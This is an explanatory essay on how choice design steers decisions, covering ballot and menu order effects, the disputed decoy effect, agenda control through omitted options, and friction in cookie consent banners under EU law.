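An item on a list can benefit from being last as well as first. In 2011 Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel tested restaurant menus, first with students in a laboratory and then with customers in a Tel Aviv café. They varied the menu so that the same dish or drink appeared sometimes at the beginning or end of its category and sometimes in the middle. Items were up to twice as popular at the beginning or end as in the middle, though the average difference was smaller.

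Candidates in the middle of the ballot also did badly in California's local elections, but those listed last had no advantage and won slightly less often than chance would predict. One possible reason for the difference is that diners can see a short list of desserts at a glance, which makes both ends stand out, while voters with a long ballot may stop reading once they find an acceptable candidate.

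The effect of order also depends on whether people read the options or hear them. Miller and Krosnick cite dozens of experiments in which people who saw a written list favoured the options near the top, which psychologists call a primacy effect. When people hear the options, the last one usually has the advantage, a recency effect. Listeners have little time to think about each option before the next, and the last is still fresh when they answer. So a customer who rings the newspaper and hears its subscription plans read out may lean towards the last one.

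Miller and Krosnick explain primacy in written lists by the way people search their memories. Voters usually look for reasons to support a candidate, and they think less about each name as they tire, so they think of the most reasons to support the names near the top. If they dislike everybody on the list, they instead think of the most objections to the early names, which benefits the last candidate.

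Miller and Krosnick's own data fit poorly with the idea that tired voters favor the first name. Voters should have been most tired by the end of Ohio's long ballots, but after they allowed for party labels, publicity and incumbents, Miller and Krosnick found that name order had less effect on later races. They suggest that tired voters may have started choosing at random, which would hide a preference for the first name, but they don't settle the question.

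Order has the least effect when people have strong preferences, as the results for presidential candidates show. Expertise protects less than one might expect, since order also affects physicians, and language models that compare two answers can favour one because of its position. Time to research the options may help more. A study of the American Anthropological Association's 1951 postal election found no order effect, and Miller and Krosnick think this was because members could look into the candidates at home before they voted.

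## Decoy options and the dispute over the attraction effect

A designer can also change people's choices by adding an option that hardly anyone will pick. The standard decoy is a dominated option, meaning it is worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none.

Lee (2014), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes an experiment by the marketing professor Itamar Simonson in which people chose between two paper shredders. Shredder A cost $56.95 and took seven sheets at a time, while shredder B cost $74.54 and took ten. Neither dominates the other, since A is cheaper and B takes more sheets. Simonson then added a decoy, shredder C, which cost more than B and had a capacity between theirs. B dominates C because it is cheaper and takes more sheets, but A does not, because C takes more sheets than A. Researchers call B the target, the option the decoy should help,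 and A the competitor.

About 21 percent of people chose B from the first pair, compared with 36 percent when C was also available. This rise is an example of the attraction effect, also known as the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance effect. The study had only 95 participants, so if half of them saw each version, the gap is about seven people.

The attraction effect breaks a rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option should never raise another option's share. For the shredders, regularity requires that

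P(B | A, B) ≥ P(B | A, B, C)

where P(B | A, B) is the share of people who choose B when the options are A and B. Shredder C may take customers from either of the others. But a person who prefers A to B has no reason to switch to B when C appears, unless C tells them something new about the other two. Models of choice in which each option has a fixed value to the chooser therefore imply regularity.

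In 1977, the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that no data had yet violated this rule. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the first violation in 1982. In that study and a follow-up, they described each product with two numbers, such as a beer's price and quality score, or the driving time to a restaurant and the quality of its food. Other researchers later reported the effect in hiring, voting, the choice of a partner, and doctors' decisions when an extra treatment option was added.

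A decoy might work for several reasons. It may give people an easy way to justify choosing the target, because the target is clearly better than the decoy. It may also make the target look like a bargain. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and a second gets 35 and costs $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. A third car gets 36 and costs $42,000, so one more mile per gallon costs another $7,000, which makes the second car's price look reasonable. The bargain explanation only works if people have numbers to compare.

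Dan Ariely made the effect famous with an example in his 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*. *The Economist* had offered web access for $59, the print edition for $125, and both together for $125, according to Think Insights' *Decoy Effect*. The print-only plan is dominated, since the combined plan adds web access at no extra cost. Ariely reported that 32 percent of his business students chose the combined plan when the print-only plan was absent, and 84 percent when it was included. In an earlier experiment with the same offer, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan found shares of 43 and 72 percent among 59 business students.

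### Numbers, pictures and words

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested the *Economist* offer on much larger groups and found no attraction effect. They first surveyed 515 picnickers in Boston. Adding the print-only plan changed the combined plan's share from 26 to 23 percent when people had to pick a plan, and from 14 to 15 percent when they could decline to subscribe.

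In a web survey of 2,003 people, the combined plan's share fell from 25 to 21 percent. That result is harder to interpret because 18 percent chose the print-only plan, which an attentive reader has little reason to want. Many respondents were probably clicking at random to get back to the page they had been trying to read.

Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. In 19 of them, people chose between things they could see, taste or recognise, such as jelly beans, films, and hotel rooms shown in photographs. The decoys included a mouldy orange, half-strength Kool-Aid and a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water". None of them significantly raised the target's share. The spring water decoy lowered the share of people choosing Volvic Spring Water over another brand from 70 percent to 52 percent. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect, and suggest that a bad product can taint others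 that resemble it.

They also tested the same choice in different forms. In one study, people chose between a 73 percent chance of winning $12 and a 28 percent chance of winning $33. The second gamble was the target, and the decoy was a 28 percent chance of winning $30. Some people read the odds as numbers, while others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. The table shows this study and two others like it.

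| Choice | How people learned the odds or quality | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Number | 26% | 56% |
| Orange juice | Number and words | 14% | 26% |
| Orange juice | Words | 26% | 22% |

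The fall for televisions shown in photographs was not statistically significant, and it did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 4,000 people. Across all their studies, they found an attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. They found none in 27 tests where people had to judge at least one attribute without a number.

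Even some of the successes may have another cause. The decoy juice was the cheapest and worst of the three, so adding it made the target the middle option, both in quality and on the page. People may have chosen the target as a compromise. Researchers could test whether its position on the page mattered by varying the order of the options, but they usually don't.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product, and only 11 attempts gave a reliable result. This was significantly fewer than expected from the statistical power of their studies, so small samples can't explain all the failures. Like Frederick and colleagues, they found much smaller effects when pictures or verbal descriptions distinguished the options.

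### The replies

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of the failed studies lacked the conditions a decoy needs. Trendl (2019), in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, lists five problems they raised:

- people already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor
- people fail to notice that the decoy is inferior
- preferences differ too much from person to person
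- the decoy is too unpleasant
- the decoy is too attractive

Several of the decoys used by Frederick and colleagues fit this list. A mouldy orange is unpleasant, and someone who loves cherry Kool-Aid is unlikely to switch to grape because a watery grape drink is also offered. But this defence also limits where the effect applies. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) regard the research as clearly limited because it has studied only people who were nearly indifferent between the options. Such people lose little if a decoy sways them. A decoy that could overcome a strong preference would matter more, and these experiments give little reason to expect one.

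Simonson argued in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that a decoy can work only if people see that the target dominates it, and that even then, things they care about more may outweigh the decoy's influence. He told Lee that shoppers who look at a television picture judge its quality in absolute terms and may stop comparing prices. He also complained that Frederick and colleagues had not repeated the earlier experiments accurately enough.

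Simonson has a point about the accuracy of the replication. In 1992, he and Amos Tversky offered people $6 or a Cross pen, and adding a less attractive pen raised the Cross pen's share from 36 to 46 percent. In the replication, the Cross pen's share fell slightly, but all the choices were hypothetical, whereas some of the original participants received what they chose. However, the original result was only marginally significant.

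The gamble results are harder for Simonson to explain. The target and decoy wheels looked the same, and the prizes were printed as $33 and $30, so the target was plainly better. Almost nobody chose the decoy. In a related study, people estimated the odds on the wheels at 71 and 28 percent on average, close to the true 73 and 28. Participants seem to have understood the choice, but the decoy still had no effect. People's failure to notice dominance may explain some of the negative results, but probably not this one.

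### Films, charts and diamonds

In a 2021 journal article, Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett reported a test with realistic options, designed to meet the critics' conditions. Participants first rated 200 popular films from 1 to 7. A few days later, they chose from sets of three. Each set had two films the participant had rated equally and a decoy that resembled one of them but that the participant had rated at least three points lower. The researchers matched films by genre and by automated analysis of their plot descriptions. For each pair of films, they made one set with a decoy for the first film and another with a decoy for the second, so that they would not mistake a preference for one film for an effect of the decoys.

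Trendl found that the 101 participants picked the target 50 percent of the time (interval 49 to 52 percent), excluding the few times they chose the decoy. Some decoys in this experiment may not have resembled their targets closely enough, but there was also no effect in a second experiment, which used pairs that people saw as more similar.

These experiments did not test regularity directly, because nobody in them chose from two films alone. Castillo notes that the name "attraction effect" covers two effects, only one of which violates regularity, and studied both in one experiment. A defender could also argue that a worse film in the same genre isn't dominated, because it may still have the better soundtrack or a favourite actor. But the same is true of most things people choose between outside a laboratory, so this defence implies that the effect applies to fewer real choices.

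Decoys may depend on whether people can see an attribute as a magnitude, rather than on whether it is shown as a number or a picture. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) separates visual attributes that people can see as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that have no scale, such as colour. If magnitudes matter, decoys should work in charts. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence of an attraction effect in two of three experiments that presented the options as points on a scatterplot, while the third was inconclusive. The shaded wheels don't fit this account well, though, since the size of a shaded area is also a magnitude.

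Diamonds are a promising product for decoys because sellers describe them by weight, price and standard grades. Wu and Cosguner describe *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), their analysis of sales at a large online jeweller, as the first test of the effect in a real product market. In an example from UBC Sauder, the business school where Wu works, a 1.05-carat diamond dominates a one-carat decoy. Prices on the site changed constantly and better diamonds sometimes cost less than worse ones, so decoys could appear without anyone planning them.

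Wu and Cosguner estimated that shoppers noticed when one diamond dominated another only 11 to 25 percent of the time. When they did, the dominating diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. Wu and Cosguner put the gain in the retailer's gross profit at 14.3 percent.

These figures come from a statistical model of sales, since nobody observed what shoppers noticed. A diamond that dominates others is also good value, and would probably sell quickly even if no shopper looked at the decoy. The estimates therefore depend on how well the model separates the effect of a good price from that of the comparison. An experiment that added and removed decoys at random could separate the two more convincingly.

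### When a decoy can be expected to work

A decoy is most likely to work on people who have no strong preference between two options and who compare them using numbers that make the target's advantage over the decoy obvious. Trendl cites an experiment by Cataldo and Cohen in which the effect was stronger when the display encouraged people to compare the options one attribute at a time, as a comparison table on a shopping site does. Other studies she cites found a weaker effect when people disliked all the options or received feedback after choosing.

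The imaginary newspaper's $118 plan meets few of these conditions. It isn't strictly dominated, because it costs $2 less than the full plan and lacks only the app, whose value readers have to judge for themselves. Someone who wants the paper for a month is also unlikely to have trouble choosing between the monthly and yearly plans. In the closest real test, the *Economist* offer, the decoy failed with both of the larger groups. The newspaper would probably gain much less from its decoy than from the ticked renewal box.

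## Leaving options off the menu

The imaginary newspaper sells its $5 weekend plan only by phone, so a reader who would have liked it best picks one of the other plans. She can untick the renewal box, scroll past the first plan and ignore the decoy because she can see them, but she can't consider a plan she has never heard of. The page is still truthful, since a price list doesn't imply that it is complete. It would contain a false claim only if the publisher added something like "These are all our plans".

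Omission fits awkwardly with the idea of a nudge, which is supposed to leave every option available. The publisher could argue that it has removed nothing, because anyone can ring up and ask for the weekend plan, but this makes little difference to a reader who has no reason to ring.

### Honest shortening

Every list of options leaves some out, and people usually want it to. A travel agent who knows 400 hotels in Lisbon might show a client only five, and the client is probably grateful. The agent has shortened the list honestly if she picked the five that best suit the client's budget and dates, but she is steering the client if she dropped their likely favourite because it pays her no commission.

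The client sees five hotels either way. To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether the agent would be happy to explain how she made the list, and whether putting the missing hotel back would probably change the client's choice. Neither question is reliable in every case. An agent might openly say that she recommends only hotels she has worked with before, even though this rule favours her business partners, and a careless agent can drop the best hotel by accident. But leaving out a hotel that is worse than another in every respect does the client no harm, and if agents had to list the options they rejected, clients could judge the rest for themselves.

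### The fault-tree experiment

People might protect themselves by allowing for whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. Their experiment, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six kinds of cause for a car not starting, such as battery or fuel problems, and a seventh heading for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 failures came under each heading. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the six causes removed. The researchers told all the students that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

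Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 percent of failures, the ignition for 14.4 percent, mischief for 5.1 percent and other problems for 7.8 percent, a total of 46.8 percent. A group whose tree left out the first three causes should therefore have put about that much under "other", but they put 14 percent there. The table shows this comparison and two more like it.

| Group | Causes removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the missing causes |
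|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the omitted causes' share went to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent among students who saw the first shortened tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

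The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students were. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "other", compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same shortened tree. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 in one and 16 in the other, so it is hard to say how real that difference is. Even so, the mechanics underestimated "other" by half in their own trade.

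The experiment was about causes, but Fischhoff extends the point to options in *Decision Making*, a chapter on the design and operation of space stations. When people list their own possible actions, they often miss obvious ones and don't sense how much they have missed, so they believe their analysis was more thorough than it was.

### Why people underestimate what is missing

Slovic and colleagues explain the result with the phrase "out of sight, out of mind". On this account, people judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a diagram brings some causes to mind at the expense of others.

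Russo and Kolzow consider two further explanations, ambiguity and credibility, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). The headings may be ambiguous, so that someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor puts it under "battery" because no other heading seems to fit better. Or people may find the tree credible and assume that its creator included the most important causes. In that case, the list works as an implied recommendation, and people who rely on it haven't forgotten anything.

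Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another mechanism in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people begin by giving every heading on a list an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. With seven headings, each starts at about 14 percent, so the starting system, ignition, mischief and "other" start with 57 percent between them. If the list is cut to four headings and "other" also has to cover the first three of these, it starts at 25 percent. A person could therefore remember the starter motor and still give "other" too small a share. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis have it too.

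The evidence for equal shares has held up fairly well, at least for estimates. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans and mostly reproduced the original results, though with weaker effects. The studies varied the wording of questions. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

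The most important exception here is the one study in which people made a choice instead of an estimate. In the original, 23 percent took a risky option when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 11 percent did when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this result. The evidence that a list distorts people's picture of what is missing is therefore stronger than the evidence that this distortion changes what they do. Omitting an option also affects choice more directly, because nobody can pick it.

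### How dropping one option can decide a vote

If one person has a settled ranking of the options, leaving one out changes the choice only if it was that person's favourite. Groups are easier to steer. Suppose three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, want to share one subscription to the newspaper and will decide by majority vote. They rank the plans like this:

- Ana reads the paper every day, and prefers the year to the month and the month to the weekend plan
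- Ben dislikes long commitments, and prefers the month to the weekend plan and the weekend plan to the year
- Chloe wants to spend as little as possible, and prefers the weekend plan to the year and the year to the month

The vote is tied if each voter picks a favourite from all three plans, but there is always a winner if somebody leaves one plan off the menu.

| Plan left out | Remaining vote | Winner |
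|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Year against month | Year, with the votes of Ana and Chloe |
| Year | Month against weekend | Month, with the votes of Ana and Ben |
| Month | Year against weekend | Weekend, with the votes of Ben and Chloe |

Whoever writes the list can therefore pick the winner by leaving out the one plan that would beat it. The publisher gets the yearly subscription it wants by keeping the weekend plan off its website, though two of the three flatmates would have preferred the weekend plan. All three vote honestly and know everything about the plans they can see.

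The example works because the majority's preferences are circular. Year beats month, month beats weekend, and weekend beats year. The order of voting can therefore determine the result, just as omitting an option can. If the flatmates first vote between the month and weekend plans, then put the winner against the year plan, the year plan wins, even though all three were put to a vote.

An agenda can even lead a group to choose one option when everyone in it prefers another. Suppose the newspaper also sells the weekend plan through a reseller for $6, and each flatmate ranks this offer just below the $5 plan. The month beats the $5 plan, the year then beats the month, and in the last round the $6 plan beats the year with the votes of Ben and Chloe. The flatmates end up paying $6 for something they could have had for $5, because the cheaper plan was eliminated in the first round.

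### Agenda control

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that such circles are common when options differ in several ways. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) treats options as points in a space with several dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, and assumes that each voter prefers points closer to his or her own ideal. Under these assumptions, either one point beats all the others, which is rare, or the circle takes in the whole space. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extends the result to much weaker assumptions about what voters want. When no point beats all the others, a series of two-way votes can lead to almost any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative, as with the $6 plan.

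Real chairs may not be able to get whatever they like, though. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that an agenda can pull a group towards the centre of the space much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably lead to moderate results. An agenda that ends far from the centre may also need a long series of votes, which could well make members suspicious.

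In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe how they got a chance to shape the agenda for a vote in which they had preferences of their own. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep, and of which types. Early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

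They concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was. The club could never have compared all of the hundreds of possible fleets in one evening, so somebody had to turn the possibilities into a short series of questions.

An agenda setter can have considerable power even with a single proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote in which the only alternative to the setter's proposal is a fall-back that the law usually fixes, such as last year's spending or no spending. Suppose a voter's ideal school budget is $10 million, and that too much money is as bad as too little. If the fall-back is $8 million, this voter will accept anything between $8 million and $12 million. If the fall-back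 is zero, the upper limit rises to just under $20 million. A setter who wants a large budget can then ask for nearly twice what the voter wants and still win, as long as $10 million is not on the ballot.

Whole issues can be left off the menu, as well as individual options. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people who study power by asking who wins disputes see only half of it, since power also lies in keeping a dispute from reaching a decision. Such power is hard to measure because there is no vote to count. Barberà and Gerber (2021), in *Deciding on what to Decide*, model a body in which some members choose the issues for debate and everyone then votes on them. The agenda setters want to include the issues they expect to win, but raising even a favourable issue could work against them. They may therefore omit an issue out of caution as well as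 to suppress it.

### When leaving an option out fails

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compared experts with laymen on shortened fault trees, reports that people who knew more about the subject made more accurate and less biased estimates but still did not fully allow for the missing causes. Knowledge probably protects people better when a particular option is removed. For example, a regular customer who has had the weekend plan before will notice that it is gone without having to estimate anything.

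Being able to ask also helps, but only if people think to ask. The fault-tree instructions warned everyone that the list was probably incomplete and included a heading for what was missing, yet the estimates were still far too low. So a line giving the weekend plan's name and price would help the newspaper's readers more than a general warning that other plans exist.

A rival source of options is even better, because the person choosing doesn't have to suspect that anything is missing. A competing newspaper has good reason to advertise its own weekend plan, as does a committee member who dislikes the agenda to propose something else. Fischhoff notes that groups can reduce or worsen errors of judgment, depending on how closely members examine each other's decisions and how independent their views are. Three advisers working from the same shortlist offer little protection against an omitted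 option.

If Ben or Chloe could add the weekend plan to the ballot, the publisher could no longer control the vote, but the flatmates would be tied again. Leaving out an option matters much less when one option beats every other. If Ben preferred the yearly plan to the weekend plan, the yearly plan would beat either rival, and leaving out one of the rivals would change nothing. Anyone who wanted a different result would have to leave out the yearly plan itself, and at least Ana would ask why it was missing.

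## Friction and unequal buttons in cookie consent banners

A designer can make an option slower to reach or easier to overlook without removing it. Cookie consent banners, which ask visitors for permission to track them, often do both. They may add friction by putting "Reject" behind an extra click, or make it less prominent by putting it on a pale button next to a bright "Accept". Experiments suggest that the extra click has a much larger effect than the button's colour.

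### A typical banner and the rules for consent

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep people logged in or remember what is in their basket, while others let advertisers follow them from site to site. Suppose the imaginary newspaper wants to use advertising cookies. Its banner has a green "Accept all" button and a grey "Manage options" link. The link opens a second page with a "Reject all" button and a switch for each purpose, such as advertising or audience measurement. A third page lists the companies that would receive the data. All the information on these pages may be true.

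Two EU laws govern cookie consent. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

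In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a preticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies, under either the GDPR or the law before it. The case concerned Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery and showed entrants a box agreeing to cookies that was already ticked.

Regulators have also objected to unequal buttons. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites guidance from Britain's data protection authority that a banner does not comply if it emphasises "agree" over "reject" or puts "reject" in a "more information" section.

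### Preticked boxes and highlighted buttons

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 banners that popular European websites were using in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. Only 3.2 percent had one button to accept and another to decline, and most had only a button to confirm. The researchers then ran three experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 of its ordinary visitors.

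One experiment compared nine cookie banners. Some had a checkbox for each category of cookies, and apart from the box for necessary cookies, these started either all ticked or all empty. Among visitors who allowed everything or nothing, 83.55 percent allowed everything when the boxes started ticked, compared with 0.16 percent when they started empty. Cookiebot, a banner supplier, gave the researchers records of about 3 million decisions on 2,000 websites, in which the corresponding figures were 98.84 and 5.59 percent.

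This gap is far larger than the average default effect of 27 percentage points, but it is weak evidence of what visitors wanted. The banner's only button, "Submit", sent whatever was ticked, so anyone who clicked it just to get rid of the banner accepted or refused everything depending on whether the boxes started ticked. The percentages also leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Of all visitors who saw preticked boxes, about 30 percent on phones and 10 percent on computers accepted everything.

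Highlighting had a smaller effect. On a banner that offered only "Accept", turning a plain text link into a coloured button raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39.2 to 50.8 percent on phones and from 21.1 to 26.9 percent on computers. Since visitors had no way to decline, the extra clicks came from people who would otherwise have ignored the banner.

Utz and colleagues also tested wording by telling some visitors that the site "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data". The wording made little difference, but all the boxes in that experiment started unticked and at most 0.1 percent of visitors accepted everything, so there was hardly any acceptance for the wording to affect.

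### Moving "reject all" to a second page

Banners elsewhere commonly hid the option to decline behind a link, though none in these experiments did. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues used a program to inspect the banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6 percent had one that took no more clicks to reach than "accept all". Only 11.8 percent met that condition, had no preticked boxes, and did not treat scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. These three conditions are only part of what the law requires.

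To measure the effect of hiding the "reject all" button, researchers built a browser extension that showed consent banners to 40 people as they browsed normally. The participants lived in the United States, where few real banners would interfere. Each person saw eight designs, four times each. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points when the banner blocked the page and by 23 points when it did not.

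People opened a banner's second or third page only 6.9 percent of the time, even though seven of the eight designs linked to one. When Nouwens and colleagues later showed participants a chart of their answers, 25 of the 40 said the answers did not fully match their ideal privacy settings. They most often attributed this to the design of the banners, and some felt that a banner had "forced them to accept" when "reject all" was one page away.

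The study had only forty participants, most of whom were young and had a degree. The researchers had also told participants to expect banners and explained how to answer them, which probably made them pay more attention than usual.

### Separating friction from prominence

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) used the same method on a larger scale in *Designing Consent*. They paid people in the United States to install a browser extension that replaced a website's own banner with one of six designs, chosen at random for each person and site. The extension then passed the person's choice on to the website where it could, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 people in the final sample first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as they liked for a week.

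The neutral design had "settings", "accept all" and "reject all" buttons in the same colour. During the week of free browsing, participants chose "accept all" in 61 percent of their responses to it, chose "reject all" in 14 percent, and closed the banner without choosing in 22 percent. On the assigned sites, the acceptance rate was 65 percent.

Some of the other designs changed two things at once. For example, the one that hid "reject all" also put "accept all" at the top. Farronato and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each change separately. The table gives their results for free browsing, in percentage points.

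| Change to the banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "reject all" behind a click | +1.7 | −9.3 | +6.0 |
| Put "accept all" behind a click | −43.1 | +6.5 | +32.5 |
| List "accept all" first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| List "reject all" first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| Grey out everything except "accept all" | −0.7 | −1.4 | +2.1 |

Hiding "reject all" cut rejections by about two thirds, while greying it out made no statistically significant difference. Friction can also steer people towards privacy. When accepting, the most popular choice, took an extra click, most people who would have accepted closed the banner instead. No company would want this design, though, and participants may have found it confusing.

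Most of the people who were put off rejecting closed the banner, and few accepted. Acceptance rose by 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. Whether the website then tracked the people who closed the banner depended on its default, which in the United States is usually to track. On a site that tracks by default, hiding "reject all" would increase the share of visits with full tracking by nearly 8 points, mostly through people who never agreed to it. Many of them would not know they were being tracked, since 52 percent of participants thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies.

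This may partly explain why Nouwens and colleagues found a much larger rise in acceptance. In the newer experiment, acceptance rose by only 6 points even on the assigned sites, where people rarely closed the banner when "reject all" was visible. The banners there had an X in the corner, so people who couldn't see "reject all" could still close the banner quickly. Differences between the two groups of participants could also explain some of the gap.

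Neither experiment shows that the effort of an extra click deters people. Moving "reject all" to another page adds a click, but it also hides the option, and some people may not realise they can still refuse. On the German shopping site, Utz and colleagues observed that about as many visitors declined everything on a banner with all the boxes visible as on one with a "Decline" button, even though using the boxes could take five or six more clicks. That suggests people who want to refuse will put up with some effort if they can see how to do it. A banner with a visible but slow "reject all" button would test this more directly.

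### What acceptance rates say about preferences

Farronato and colleagues conclude that many people are happy to accept cookies. Participants who accepted often said they trusted the website, found accepting easier, or wanted the site to work properly. The researchers estimate from the pattern of choices that 45 percent of people strongly prefer to accept, 18 percent strongly prefer to reject, and 37 percent are more selective.

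The share of people who want to be tracked may not be 61 percent. Everybody in the study had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, which people who care most about privacy would probably refuse to do. In the January version of *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) reports a follow-up survey in which the participants' attitudes to privacy were similar to those of separate American and European samples. This makes the sample look less unusual, but a survey can't show how Europeans would respond to the banners.

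People in such experiments may also click "accept" out of habit learned from years of banners without a real choice, according to a warning cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025). When a banner is easy to ignore, many people don't answer. In a study cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 68 percent of visitors ignored or closed a banner that let them accept or reject everything, 25.4 percent accepted and 5.3 percent rejected.

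The German experiment is further evidence that the 61 percent does not reflect a fixed preference. Hardly anyone there accepted all the cookies when doing so meant ticking several empty boxes. Empty boxes and three equal buttons could both pass for neutral designs, yet most people accept when shown the buttons. Many people seem to have a preference so weak that a few seconds of effort can outweigh it in either direction.

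### French fines and changes to banners

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has imposed some of the largest fines for making cookies harder to reject than to accept. At the end of 2021, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. *Cookiescanner* (2023) links the Google fine to showing the option to refuse only after another click. A year later, the CNIL fined Microsoft €60 million and TikTok €5 million, partly for the same reason.

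In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million. It objected, among other things, that Google steered people creating an account towards cookies for personalised advertising. The fine also covered adverts placed among the emails in Gmail.

In October 2026, the CNIL fined two companies behind the French retailer Fnac €7 million because their shopping app tracked people without consent, even after they refused. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* says that the tracker recorded users' browsing history to recommend products and train the recommendation algorithm. Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, reports that about 37,400 people used the app each day, and that Fnac had a month to comply or face a penalty of €10,000 a day. A "reject" option that leaves tracking on is close to a false claim, so a ban on lying might well cover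 it.

The CNIL also has a faster procedure for simple cases, with fines of up to €20,000. It issued 38 such sanctions between June and October 2026, totaling €302,800, according to *CNIL's Fast-Track Fines*, an article by Cookie Gate, a company that sells consent software. Cookies were one of the main issues, but the published total does not show how many cases involved a hidden way to refuse them.

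Some banners changed after the large fines. In April 2022 Google began adding a "Reject all" button next to "Accept all" for users in Europe. Surveys have covered different websites and counted different things, so it is harder to say how far other sites followed. *Cookiescanner* cites a manual check of 300 news sites that found obstruction, meaning designs that make refusing harder, in 43 percent of banners. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 87 percent of British sites that lacked an equally accessible "reject all" button in 2019.

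In newer designs, the friction may also have moved to places that a check of the first page would miss. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) presents a program that clicks through a banner and monitors which cookies the site sets. The program often found obstacles to withdrawing consent, and cookies set before the visitor had chosen or after a refusal. It also looks for sites that charge visitors who refuse tracking. Adding a "reject all" button to the first page does not fix any of these problems.

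### Proposals to change the cookie rules

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a directive, COM(2026) 1110, to simplify consumer protection rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would amend the ePrivacy Directive, the source of the consent requirement for cookies. Banners do not have to change yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must first agree on a text.

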